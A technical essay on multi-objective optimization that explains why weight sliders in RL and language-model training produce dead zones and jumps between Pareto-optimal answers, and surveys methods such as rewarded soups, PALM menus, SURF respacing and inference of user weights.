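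Degrave and Korshunova add that most fronts have both dents and outward curves. On these fronts, runs end up on one side of a dent or the other depending on where they start. A slight change in the weight can send a run from the same starting point to a distant part of the front.

In theory, randomizing removes dents, but only if the model can represent the required policies. Hu, Xian and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) that limited capacity can create dents even in simple linear networks. In their example, three prediction tasks share a one-unit layer. The achievable results form four curved surfaces, and the balanced result lies in a valley where three of them meet. On each surface, the direction of improvement leads away from the valley, so no choice of weights produces the balanced result.

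If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can reach the best result on every task at once. The front is then a single point, and all weights lead to it. The whole slider is a true dead zone because there is no trade-off to control.

When separate runs give similar results, either explanation is possible. Lu and colleagues trained a language model on math problems with three sets of weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Under GRPO, accuracy was 83.2 percent when it had half the total weight and 83.7 percent when it had a quarter. The run with the lower accuracy weight also gave shorter answers (650 tokens on average instead of 701) and a higher clarity score (0.970 instead of 0.962).

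The second run did better than the first on all three measures, so it would have a higher weighted sum even at the first run's weights, assuming its shorter answers also earned more of the conciseness reward. By the test, then, the first run missed a better policy. The same happened with a second training algorithm, RLOO, but not with a third, REINFORCE. The differences are small and each figure is an average over several checkpoints, so noise could explain them.

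### Warm starts and the direction of the sweep

To save time, a developer may use a warm start, which begins training for each new weight from the previous weight's result. This can make the switch depend on the direction of the sweep.

Suppose training can change an answer only in small steps, and the only route between B and C passes through D. D beats B only above w = 0.75 and beats C only below 0.5, so between those weights, training that has reached either B or C stays there:

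| w | Best answer | Sweeping up from 0 | Sweeping down from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | B | B | B |
| 0.5 | B | B | C |
| 0.6 | B | B | C |
| 0.7 | C | B | C |
| 0.8 | C | C | C |

(At 0.5, C and D tie on the way down, and the table lists C on the assumption that training stays there.) Physicists call this dependence on direction hysteresis. The upward sweep makes B's dead zone look longer than it is, and the downward sweep makes it look shorter. Running the sweep both ways reveals the problem, and the test shows which result is right. At 0.7, for example, B scores 6.6 and C scores 7.2.

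Starting every run from the same model avoids this dependence on direction, but the switch can still happen at the wrong weight. On the dented front above, runs that all start at x = 0.25 switch at a weight of about 0.56 instead of 0.5.

### One network that takes the weight as an input

A single network that covers all weights has to learn the jump from B to C at a weight of 0.625. Its output normally varies smoothly with the weight, so near 0.625 it tends to return something between B and C.

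The harm from an in-between result depends on what the network outputs. If it outputs probabilities, the result is a random choice between B and C, whose average lies on the front's flat segment. At w = 0.55, an even mixture loses only 0.3 points compared with always returning B. If the network outputs a movement, the result can be much worse. A robot that should pass an obstacle on the left at one weight and on the right at another may drive into it at the weights between.

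CAPQL smooths the jump with an entropy bonus. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) instead replaces the weighted sum with a smoothed version of the Chebyshev function, which depends on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point.

To see why this removes the jump, take (9, 9) as the ideal point and let the chatbot return C with probability p and B otherwise. Its average shortfall is 3 − 3p on thoroughness and 1 + 5p on brevity. With almost no smoothing, the best p makes the two weighted shortfalls equal:

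w·(3 − 3p) = (1 − w)·(1 + 5p), so p = (4w − 1)/(5 − 2w)

The chance of C is 0 percent at w = 0.25, 25 percent at 0.5, 50 percent at 0.7 and 100 percent at 1. Below 0.25, the chatbot mixes A and B in the same way. The average scores change continuously across the whole slider, though each user still gets one of the three answers.

Kubo and colleagues prove that each set of positive weights has a single best outcome, and that the outcome changes at a bounded rate as long as no weight gets too close to zero. The proof covers exact solutions of problems with finitely many states and actions. The neural network version of their method had the best average rank for hypervolume on eight control tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it responds smoothly to changes in the weights.

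*Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to generate a robot policy's parameters from the weights. It produced a nearly continuous front on six of seven tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, many weights led to one corner of the front, and two similar weights gave clearly different policies. Shu and colleagues attribute this to flat and dented parts of the front that a weighted sum can't select. That would make the long range of weights leading to one corner a true dead zone, but their method had the lowest hypervolume of the three they compared on this task, so it may have missed better policies.

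On some tasks, the result of the sweep depends heavily on where training starts. Initializing the run for each weight setting from a single policy trained with equal weights raised hypervolume by more than 40 percent on two tasks and changed it by less than 10 percent, up or down, on the others.

Networks can also fail to respond because of how the training algorithm combines the objectives. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that as policies approached the front, the gradients of two objectives often settled into opposing each other 30 to 55 percent of the time. Opposition is normal there, since improving one objective means losing on another. But PPO, a common training algorithm, limits the size of each update. If it combines the objectives before applying this limit, it can discard a useful signal from one of them.

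### Common measures that miss unresponsive networks

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that takes weights as input with two agents that ignore them. In the game Snake, one of the agents that ignored the weights had an expected utility of 1.990, slightly above the 1.971 of the agent that used them. For each weight, expected utility counts the agent's best result, even if the agent produced it at a different weight, so it hides cases where the agent responds wrongly to the weight it was given.

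One proposed measure is the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its score. In Tetris, the three correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. In Snake, one was 0.96 and another was −0.66, so the agent tended to do worse on that objective as its weight increased. An exact optimizer never does worse on an objective when that objective's weight rises and the other weights shrink in proportion, so a strong negative correlation is good evidence of a training failure.

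A high correlation between a weight and its objective doesn't rule out dead zones. The four-answer slider returns only three answers, yet the rank correlation between its weight and thoroughness is about 0.93. A correlation near zero is also inconclusive, because an objective can stay flat when no better behavior is available.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure much closer to the test. They use a baseline agent as the rival and count a weight as abandoned if their agent's weighted sum at that weight is less than 90 percent of the baseline's.

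Hindsight relabeling is a training shortcut. An agent stores its past attempts along with the weights it was given, and relabeling replaces those weights with ones that match the trade-off it achieved. For example, a one-legged robot asked to balance speed against effort may fall over after a short shuffle. Relabeling then trains it to treat the shuffle as the right response to some other weights. When this happens many times, the network gets little training on the rest of the weight range.

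Relabeling made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and better in one. In the 19 that got worse, the agents abandoned an average of 69 percent of the weights. Mixing three parts requested weights with one part achieved weights reduced this to 6 percent.

Counting distinct behaviors would have been misleading. In one case, the agent kept a variety of behaviors but did worse at every weight. In the case that improved, it settled on a good corner and abandoned only 10 percent of the weights, so most of its flat response was harmless.

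In GPI-PD, one of the algorithms in the study, the agent runs a version of the test before each action. It scores the policies it learned for other weights under the current weights, then chooses the best action. This can improve results at a weight that training covered poorly, if the agent's estimates of future scores are accurate.

### Merging specialists' parameters

*Rewarded soups* (2023) avoids training for every weight by merging specialists. A developer trains one model per objective, usually from the same starting model, and averages their parameters:

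merged parameters = w·(thoroughness specialist) + (1 − w)·(brevity specialist)

The parameters move along a straight line as w changes, so the model's probabilities change continuously. But they can still change very unevenly.

In the simplest case, merging gives exactly the right answer. Suppose the developer trains both specialists with the same penalty strength β and the logarithms of the model's probabilities change linearly with its parameters, apart from the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Compared with the reference, the thoroughness specialist adds r1/β to the logarithm of each response's probability, and the brevity specialist adds r2/β. The merged model adds

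(w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2)/β

which is what the best policy for weight w adds. At β = 0.1, with all four answers equally likely under the reference, the brevity specialist almost always returns A and the thoroughness specialist almost always returns C. Merged at w = 0.4, they almost always return B, an answer that neither specialist normally gives.

The merged model also has the dead zones of the best policy. Between B and C, its behavior changes mostly within a range of 0.05 on the slider, even though its parameters change at a constant rate.

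Real networks are not linear, so the merged model can leave the Pareto front. Suppose a model writes fluently only when the product of two parameters is 1. One specialist has both parameters at 1 and the other has both at −1, so both write fluently. Averaging them sets both parameters to 0, and the merged model loses that fluency. Specialists that start from the same model and stay close to it are less likely to differ like this. *Rewarded soups* reports Pareto-optimal results on several large tasks, but a developer still has to check merges of new specialists.

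A flat stretch in a merged sweep is a true dead zone if a model trained directly for the same weight has no higher weighted sum. If the directly trained model scores higher, the merged path has missed part of the front.

### Mixing while the model writes

A developer can also leave the parameters alone and combine several models' probabilities. Multiplying them, with the weights as exponents, gives the same exact result as merging in the simple case, this time without assuming a linear network:

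(specialist 1)^w · (specialist 2)^(1 − w)

This holds for the probabilities of whole responses, but the software combines probabilities one token at a time, which is only an approximation. The brevity specialist's probability for an opening word depends on how that specialist would continue, and the mixed model may continue differently.

Averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them makes the sweep perfectly even but gives poor results. At w = 0.4, the chatbot would return A about 60 percent of the time and C about 40 percent, for average scores of (4.8, 6.6). B has higher scores on both objectives, so an evenly spread sweep can be well inside the front.

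*MATO* compared several methods by varying the weights on helpfulness and humor from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. Three of them required training:

- MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each weight
- RiC, which trains one model to read the weights in its prompt
- MOD, which trains a specialist for each objective and mixes them during decoding

All three trained methods gave evenly spread fronts, but their overall results were generally lower than those of the methods without training. Writing the weights into the prompt of an ordinary model gave strong but unevenly spread results. So did OPAD, which amplifies the effect of such a prompt on each next token. MATO's own method, which also needs no training, gave much more evenly spread results than either.

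The fronts are probably uneven because a single prompt describing all the objectives doesn't make their relative importance clear to the model. A flat response from these prompt-based methods therefore more likely means that the model is failing to follow the weight than that the sweep has hit a dead zone.

MATO also changes the user's weights during generation. It keeps a running score for each objective, multiplies that objective's weight by exp(−score/τ), and then rescales the weights to add up to one. In the main experiments, τ was 1. With two equally weighted objectives, if helpfulness has a running score two points higher than the other, its weight drops from 0.5 to 0.12. If the user gave helpfulness a weight of 0.8, the same lead lowers it to 0.35.

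This correction helps prevent the model from neglecting an objective, but it can cancel the user's change. Moving the slider from 0.5 to 0.8 has no effect on the current weights if helpfulness is also 1.39 points further ahead. The correction may therefore cause a flat response even where a different answer has a higher weighted sum at the user's chosen weight.

### A robot that worked best near one weight

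Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, steered a simulated robot arm to move a rod through particular gaps between six obstacles without touching anything. The robot's policy plans a path by gradually refining random noise, and the steering method adjusted the path at each stage to reduce a weighted sum of two penalties. The penalty for missing the requested gaps had a fixed weight of 1, and the weight on avoiding obstacles ranged from 0.001 to 1,000. On a slider from 0 to 1, an obstacle weight of 1 would be at 0.5 and a weight of 10 at about 0.91.

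The robot reached the goal without contact in 35 percent of attempts at a weight of 0.001, in all attempts at 1, and in 90 percent at 10, 100 and 1,000. At the three highest weights, it had largely stopped following the requested route, so it succeeded about as often as it did without steering. The success rate alone makes the flat stretch from 10 to 1,000 look like a dead zone with good performance.

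The path found at a weight of 1 was better on both success and following the route, so it might also have the lower weighted cost at a weight of 1,000, depending on the costs the steering method actually used. The obstacle cost starts to rise before the rod touches anything, so a detour could have a lower weighted cost than a successful path through a narrow gap. In that case the steering method applies its costs correctly, but they are a poor match for what the user wants.

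The best weight also changed with the step size, which determines how far each nudge moves the path. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Weight on avoiding obstacles | Step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.6 | 93.3 | 73.3 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 89.4 | 77.2 | 52.8 |

A weight of 1 was best at the smallest step size, but 0.1 was best at the largest. The path with the lowest weighted cost doesn't depend on the step size, so at least some of these results come from the steering method rather than the shape of the front. Repeating part of a sweep with a different step size is an easy way to check for this effect.

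Jia and How's alternative prioritizes avoiding obstacles instead of trading it off against other goals. It adjusts the strength of each correction so that the obstacle cost falls at a target rate. At the step size they used for the sweep, the robot succeeded every time with target rates from 0.1 to 1,000. This flat response is deliberate, because the user never wanted to trade collisions for a better route.

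## Tuning weights by hand: what misleads the user and what helps

Suppose a user has the slider at 0.3, gets answer B and wants a bit more detail, but C would be far too long. The chatbot returns B again at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, then C at 0.7. The user tries finer steps and gets C at 0.65, B at 0.62 and C at 0.63. Halving the range from 0.6 to 0.7 ten times leaves a gap of about 0.0001, with B on one side and C on the other. D never appears, although it may be just what the user wanted.

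### What the user is likely to conclude

After three steps without any change in the answer, the user may well think the slider is broken, but the weighted sums do change. B's lead over the runner-up is 0.5 points at 0.3, 1.0 at 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.2 at 0.6. If the software showed this lead next to the answer, the user would know that the slider works and, at 0.6, that the answer is close to switching.

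Doubling the weight on thoroughness from 0.3 to 0.6 has no effect, so the user could also conclude that thoroughness doesn't matter. A developer who believed this might drop the objective to simplify the system. The chatbot would then return A, losing four points of thoroughness. Small changes to a weight show only whether the objective affects the choice near the current setting.

Two users who set the thoroughness weight to 0.3 and 0.6 were looking at the same answer when they stopped, so the difference may only reflect where each happened to stop, not how much each wants thoroughness. The difference can still matter later. If an update raises C's brevity from 3 to 4, C takes over from B at about 0.57 instead of 0.625. The user at 0.6 then gets C while the user at 0.3 still gets B, though neither asked to be treated differently.

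When the sweep jumps to C, it shows only that no compromise has the highest weighted sum, but the user may conclude that none exists.

Kim and colleagues give an example of a flat stretch. They steered a language model by mixing two specialists as it wrote, one trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and asked it whether killing rabbits for fun is wrong. With all the weight on one objective, the model replied that it isn't wrong. With equal weights, it gave nearly the same reply, with a few garbled words. With about 0.7 of the weight on the other objective, it replied that people generally consider it wrong, and with all the weight on that objective, it replied that the answer depends on your perspective.

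A user who started from equal weights could therefore move the slider all the way to one end and get the same reply, while a much smaller move in the other direction would reverse the reply's moral judgment. This result comes from only one prompt. Kim and colleagues also didn't check whether a different reply would have had a higher weighted sum at equal weights, so the flat stretch could be a dead zone or the policy's failure to follow the weight.

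### Studies of people tuning weights

No published study seems to have measured how people cope with dead zones. The closest is a small experiment in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 reinforcement learning practitioners were asked to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation where a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The paper cites Booth and colleagues (2023), who found that people struggle to tune even four weights in much simpler tasks. Lunar Lander is harder partly because its rewards are on very different scales, so equal weights work badly.

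The participants watched 15 pairs of video clips and learned which clip in each pair an expert preferred. They then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After every change, the software showed the weighted score of each clip, so they could check whether the expert's choice scored higher. Six participants also saw an overall alignment score, which runs from −1 if the expert's choice scores lower in every pair to 1 if it scores higher in every pair.

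Participants did not see the behavior their weights would produce, because training an agent after every change would have taken too long. When the researchers later trained agents on the final weights, the agents for the six participants who had the alignment score landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. Participants with the score also reported about 30 percent less mental effort. Tuning was laborious in both groups. Participants made an average of 44 changes with the score and 50 without it.

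These averages are rough because they come from 11 people. In the group without the score, the mean and standard error are both 0.20, which is only possible if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's weights almost never did. Jumps would produce this all-or-nothing pattern, but so could training runs that failed for other reasons.

The alignment score would help the chatbot's user as well, because it can change inside a dead zone. It changes whenever two options swap places in the ranking, while the returned answer changes only when a different option takes first place. The four answers form six pairs, which swap at weights of 0.2, 0.44, 0.46, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. Suppose the user ranks the answers D, B, C, A. The alignment score is 0 at 0.3 and 0.4, rises to 0.55 at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 at 0.6, although the chatbot returns B at all four settings. The highest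 score is 0.67, for weights between 0.46 and 0.5. Since no weight gives a score of 1, the user learns that the slider can't express this ranking and can stop searching.

Radiotherapy planners use sliders to balance irradiating a tumor against sparing the organs around it. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* describes software that first optimizes several weighted sums to prepare at least n + 1 treatment plans for n objectives, and about 4n by default. The physician then gets one slider per objective. Moving a slider blends the finished plans and immediately updates a picture of the dose.

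The physician therefore adjusts a blend of plans rather than the weights, which avoids much of the problem. Two plans differ in how much radiation each beam delivers, and a machine can deliver an amount in between. Even if a wide range of weights had produced the same plan, the slider would still move smoothly from that plan to the next.

Other radiotherapy tools give the user more to compare:

- In *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, the planner can keep one dose picture on screen as a reference while moving the sliders.
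- In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment plans*, three novices chose plans for head and neck cancer with sliders and a table whose colored markers showed which clinical criteria each plan met.

The study with novices had a good outcome, as its title indicates. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (2026) describes a tool that automates the whole process for prostate cancer. The tool's plans were no worse than manual ones, though the sample was small. These studies evaluated the finished plans, so they provide little evidence about how a flat stretch affects the person moving the slider.

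### Finding the corners directly

A developer can spare the user a blind search by finding the corners in advance. For two objectives, the standard method is dichotomic search, which Cohon described in 1978 and Aneja and Nair in 1979. Przybylski and colleagues explain how it uses the answers found so far to choose the next weight. On the four answers, it takes five steps:

| Weight | Reason for testing it | Result |
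|---|---|---|
| 0 | only brevity counts | A |
| 1 | only thoroughness counts | C |
| 6/13, or about 0.46 | A and C tie | B, with 7.08 against 5.77 for A and C |
| 0.2 | A and B tie | nothing better than A and B |
| 0.625 | B and C tie | nothing better than B and C |

The search can stop here. At the weight where B and C tie, any answer above the line from B to C would have a higher weighted sum than either. The test at 0.625 found no such answer, so there is no corner between B and C. The test at 0.2 likewise rules out a corner between A and B.

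Dichotomic search takes 2k − 1 steps on a front with k corners if each successful test finds a new corner. Two steps find the ends, k − 2 find the other corners, and k − 1 confirm that no other corner lies between neighbors. An even sweep can take many more. If D were at (7.6, 5.6), where it wins only from 0.6 to 0.65, dichotomic search would find it and finish in seven steps, while an even sweep would need more than 20 settings to be sure of hitting that range.

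Optimistic Linear Support applies the same idea to policies that make a series of decisions. It looks for a convex coverage set, which *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines as a set that contains a best policy for every weight. It is called optimistic because it first tests the weight at which an undiscovered policy could bring the largest improvement.

The developer can calculate that improvement because the best weighted sum is convex in the weight. After the first three steps, the best sum is 9 at both ends and 7.08 at 6/13, and between these weights it can't rise above the straight lines joining the three values. At 0.2 the line is at 8.17 and A and B both score 7.6, so a new answer could add at most 0.57. At 0.625 a new answer could add up to 0.91, so the method tests that weight first. A developer willing to lose up to 0.91 points could skip both tests.

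Once the search is finished, the slider needs only three stops, each labeled with the answer it produces. The user no longer wastes time on steps that don't change the answer, but still can't get D.

The search becomes harder with more objectives because the corners no longer have a natural order. With three objectives, the simple method takes the next weights from the plane through three known points, but these weights may not all be positive. In the three-cost example from earlier, the plane through the three starting solutions gives weights of 1, −40 and −28, so the method stops without finding the fourth solution. Przybylski and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that repeatedly computes the convex hull of the known points.

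Checking a finished list also takes work. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) studies an agent whose first action must come from a limited menu, and allows negative weights. It proves that a menu loses nothing at any weight only if it still lets the agent reach every corner. In the worst case, confirming this takes as many test weights as there are corners. For the chatbot, testing 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 would be enough, because each is inside a different dead zone. But a developer has to know the zones to choose these weights.

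When the scores are averages, the front often has too many corners to find them all. The front for the 100 prompts in the earlier example has 101 corners, so finding them all would take 201 steps. If each step requires training a model, the developer has to settle for an approximation.

### A short menu of policies

PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), the algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose, produces a short list of policies that approximates the full range. For every choice of weights, at least one policy on the list has a weighted sum of at least

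(1 − ε)·(best possible sum) − δ

where ε and δ are tolerances that the developer controls. If the training objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference model, the sums include it too.

PALM first lays out a grid of weights, with finer steps where a weight is small. An even grid with steps of 0.1 is too coarse there because it may round a weight of 0.05 up to 0.1, doubling it. PALM then trains a policy for a grid point only if it can't already show that an existing policy is good enough. One way to show this is the convexity argument from the previous section. Finally, PALM removes policies that the others can replace.

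With a tolerance of one point, the chatbot's developer could stop after finding A, B and C, since no undiscovered answer could raise the best sum by more than 0.91. The last stage would then remove A, because B is never more than one point behind it, even at w = 0. At every weight, B or C is within one point of the best sum.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with d objectives, the menu never needs more than

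d·(2 + (6/μ)·log(1/α))^(d − 1)

policies. The parameters μ and α control the tolerances. ε is at most 2μ, and without a penalty δ is at most 3dα times the largest total reward a policy can get. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 560 policies for two objectives and 230,000 for three. No developer would offer a menu that long, so the bound is mainly useful for showing that a finite menu always suffices.

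The menus in the experiments had at most six policies. Kim and colleagues measured the largest share of the weighted sum that a user could lose at any of the test weights, compared with a policy optimized for that weight. These are the results for the largest menu on each task:

| Task | Objectives | Menu size | Policies PALM tried | Worst loss, PALM | Worst loss, even weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
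| Math problems | 2 | 3 | 6 to 13 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 6 | 14 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 5 | 11 to 12 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

In most of these runs, PALM tried two to four times as many policies as it kept, while the menus with even weights included every policy tried, so some of PALM's advantage comes from having more policies to choose from. In a fairer comparison on the math problems, an evenly spaced grid went through the same search and removal stages with a similar number of training runs. The grid's worst loss was 3.3 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for PALM in the same two runs.

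The reduction in training is much larger when the baseline is a separate policy for every grid point. On HelpSteer, the grid had 14,911 points, and PALM trained at most 12 policies.

PALM didn't win every comparison. For example, with only two policies for the safety task, the even menu lost at most 0.029 points and PALM lost 0.053, on rewards scaled from 0 to 1.

A small loss in the weighted sum doesn't guarantee that the user will accept the result. At w = 0.1, B's sum is only 0.5 below A's, but someone who wants a one-line answer will notice that B is four points more thorough. The menu of B and C also lacks a compromise. At w = 0.625, D's sum is within 0.5 points of the best, which would meet a tolerance of one point. PALM leaves D out because it searches only for policies that are best at some weight. A developer who wants to offer D has to collect candidates another way, such as keeping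 every sampled answer that no other answer dominates.

A menu does solve one problem completely. The user compares finished answers and doesn't have to guess what a number will do.

### Respacing the slider

If a front is smooth but the slider moves along it unevenly, the developer can change the spacing of the weights. Jiang and colleagues do this with SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front), which works as follows:

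1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a policy for each.
2. Measure the distance between the scores of neighboring policies and add up these distances along the front.
3. Fit a curve that gives the distance covered at each weight, and read off the weights that divide the total distance into equal parts.
4. Continue training the policies at the new weights, then repeat from the second step.

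Each round moves the estimated curve only part of the way, typically 30 percent, toward the new measurements, which keeps the weights from swinging back and forth. The final slider can show the position along the front, so 50 percent means halfway along it by distance.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this works for two objectives under certain conditions. With N gaps between the policies, the error in the estimated curve falls in proportion to 1/N². The proof assumes that the speed along the front is never zero, which rules out true dead zones. It also assumes that every weight has a single best outcome and that this outcome changes smoothly with the weight, which rules out jumps.

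The four answers violate both conditions. The answer jumps from A to B at a weight of 0.2, a distance of about 4.1, and from B to C at 0.625, a distance of about 5.8. A respaced slider would therefore set the weight to 0.2 for the first 41 percent of its length and to 0.625 for the rest. This would remove the dead zones, but the answer at each position would depend on how the software breaks ties.

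Respacing the slider can help when there is a penalty for leaving the reference model, because the chatbot then mixes B and C over a range of weights. If the reference returns B and C equally often and β is 0.1, the chatbot returns C a quarter of the time at a weight of 0.611, half of the time at 0.625 and three quarters of the time at 0.639. These weights are all within 0.03 of each other, so a user would have trouble finding them on the original slider. A respaced slider could space them evenly.

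Jiang and colleagues used such a penalty in their version of Deep Sea Treasure, with β at 1.5 and a reference policy that moves at random. The penalty explains why the front was smooth and had more than two reachable points. Many of the policies for six evenly spaced weights took nearly the same routes, while six weights chosen by SURF gave routes that shifted gradually from the valuable treasures to the short trips. In a separate comparison with 16 weights, SURF more than doubled the hypervolume.

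These are the ratios of the longest gap between neighboring results to the shortest, where 1 would be perfectly even:

| Task | Even weights | SURF | Optimistic Linear Support | Merged specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.16 | 1.45 | 26.85 | 1.04 |
| Fishwood | 1.75 | 1.12 | 2.49 | 1.90 |
| Underpowered car | 74.96 | 3.75 | 9.47 | 489.94 |
| Reddit summaries | 5.89 | 2.93 | not tested | 161.20 |

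Optimistic Linear Support looks for the best policy at every weight and doesn't try to space the results evenly, so its high ratio on Deep Sea Treasure isn't a failure. The merged specialists had the most even spacing on that task, but their results were inside the front, so a user would have moved smoothly through inferior policies.

The evidence for language models is weaker. On the Reddit task, Jiang and colleagues gave each of six weights the same amount of training with both methods. SURF's ratio of 2.93 has a standard deviation of 5.35 across ten batches of prompts. Since a ratio can't be below 1, at least one batch must have been very uneven. A more stable measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average, fell from 0.65 to 0.30, which suggests that respacing helped. For the merged specialists, a ratio of 161 means that the shortest step between settings was tiny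 compared with the longest. Their hypervolume was 0.75, compared with 3.76 for even weights and 4.03 for SURF.

A respaced slider still depends on the units of the scores. If the developer scores thoroughness out of 100, almost all of the measured distance comes from thoroughness, and equal steps can hide large changes in brevity. Jiang and colleagues also measure distance between averages, so the answer to a single prompt can still jump. If the developer continues training the same policies when the front isn't smooth, a policy can get stuck at its old behavior after its weight changes, as in the warm-start example.

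### Mixing corners and setting targets

The slider could instead set the chance of getting C rather than B, which gives every point on the flat segment between them its own slider position. A company that wants slightly longer answers on average could then get them without a penalty or a precisely tuned weight.

A slider that sets the chance of getting C instead of B works badly for someone who judges it by trying it. If the chance of C is one in three, three tries will all return B about 30 percent of the time, and the user may conclude that nothing has changed. Reliably telling a 30 percent chance from a 40 percent chance takes around 350 answers at each setting. Showing the chance next to the slider would remove that confusion, but the user would still get either B or C. A radiotherapy machine can give one patient a blend of two plans, but averaging the scores of two texts doesn't produce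 a text with the average scores.

A user who wants D can get it by setting a target instead of a weight, for example by asking for the most thorough answer with a brevity of at least 5. If the ideal point is (9, 9), the Chebyshev function also selects D for weights between about 0.57 and 0.75.

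## Inferring weights from the behavior a user accepts

A system that personalizes a chatbot has to infer w from the answer a user picks. Suppose the user sees all four answers and picks B. If the user wants the highest weighted sum, every weight from 0.2 to 0.625 explains the choice equally well. This range is B's dead zone on the slider, and the system can't narrow w any further from this choice alone.

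### The range of weights behind a choice

The range depends on what else the user saw:

| Answers the user saw | Weights that explain picking B |
|---|---|
| B only | 0 to 1 |
| A and B | 0.2 to 1 |
| B and C | 0 to 0.625 |
| A, B and D | 0.2 to 0.75 |
| All four | 0.2 to 0.625 |

The route a user takes to a slider position therefore affects which weights can be inferred from it. Suppose two users start at 0, where the chatbot returns A, and end at 0.3, where it returns B. The first stops as soon as B appears, which shows only a preference for B over A, so the weight could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The second goes on to 0.7, sees C and comes back, which also shows a preference for B over C and lowers the upper end to 0.625. A system that stores 0.3 for both users loses this difference and records a far more precise weight than either user's choices support.

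Further choices narrow the range because the weight must be consistent with all of them. Bachtler proves that the weights for each option form a convex set, so several choices together leave one unbroken range, or no weights if the choices contradict each other.

Accepting an answer is weaker than picking it as the best. A user may stop at B because it is good enough. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit a person's feedback the feasible set, and they include a version for people whose behavior falls short of the best by at most some tolerance t. If the user accepts anything within 0.5 points of the best, A may lead B by up to 0.5 and so may C:

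9 − 7w − (8 − 2w) ≤ 0.5, so w ≥ 0.1

3 + 6w − (8 − 2w) ≤ 0.5, so w ≤ 0.69

A tolerance of t moves each end of the range outward by t/(Δ1 + Δ2), so it matters most where neighboring answers have similar scores. At a tolerance of 1, accepting B is consistent with every weight from 0 to 0.75. Users don't state their tolerance, so the system has to assume one, and that assumption can affect the inferred weights more than the user's choice does.

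### Choices on curved and flat fronts

On a smoothly curved front, the slope at the point a user chooses determines their weight exactly. On the nearly straight front from earlier, which a slider crosses entirely between weights of 0.474 and 0.524, a user who picks x = 0.3 must have a weight of about 0.49.

Setting weights is a very poor way to steer along this front, but the weight is easy to infer from the behavior a user accepts. Near the middle, an error of 0.2 in x changes the estimated weight by only 0.01. The estimate is much less precise at the two ends. For example, a user who picks x = 0 could have any weight up to 0.474. It is also less precise if the user accepts anything within 0.01 of the best. The midpoint then fits weights from about 0.48 to 0.52, which is most of the range that selects any compromise.

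A choice on a flat segment identifies a single weight, but that weight can be wrong. Suppose a user picks a mixture that returns C one time in three and B otherwise. Only w = 0.625 is consistent with this choice. At that weight, B, C and all their mixtures tie, so the user should be just as happy with B every time. A user who strictly prefers the mixture isn't maximizing a weighted sum of average scores. The system can check for this by offering B alone or C alone. If the user objects, the estimate of 0.625 is wrong.

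### When no weight explains the choice

If the user picks D, the range is empty. A system that has to produce a number can choose the weight at which D trails the best answer by the least. That weight is 0.625, where the gap is 0.5. It then passes 0.625 to the policy, which returns B or C and never D. If the user picks D again, the system computes 0.625 again.

More comparisons make the estimated weight look more certain without making it any better. Suppose the system allows for noise with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a user prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their weighted sums, divided by β. The user prefers D to B ten times and D to C ten times. At β = 1, the best fit is still 0.625, but at that weight the model gives each of the user's replies only a 38 percent chance. The 20 replies would be about 275 times more likely under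 a coin toss, so comparing the fit with a coin toss would expose the problem.

Operations research also studies how to infer the weights or other parameters behind a decision, and calls this inverse multi-objective optimization. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) sets up the problem for people whose objectives conflict. In *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization*, Chan and Lee (2017) show how badly a least-bad estimate can go wrong. In their example, a person's decision has costs of 13.25 and 9.65 and isn't on the Pareto front, and the only weights that satisfy the optimality conditions are both zero.

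An earlier method by Keshavarz and colleagues looks for the weights that violate these conditions least, and it rules out the useless answer by fixing one of the weights at 1. Whichever of the two weights the analyst fixes, the estimate for the other is 0. For the same decision, this technical convention therefore determines which cost appears to be the only one that matters.

Chan and Lee instead look for a point on the front that changes every objective consistently, for example by the same amount. In their tests on clinical data from prostate cancer radiotherapy, weights that preserved the original trade-off gave treatments of similar clinical quality, while other estimates could lead to treatments that violated clinical criteria.

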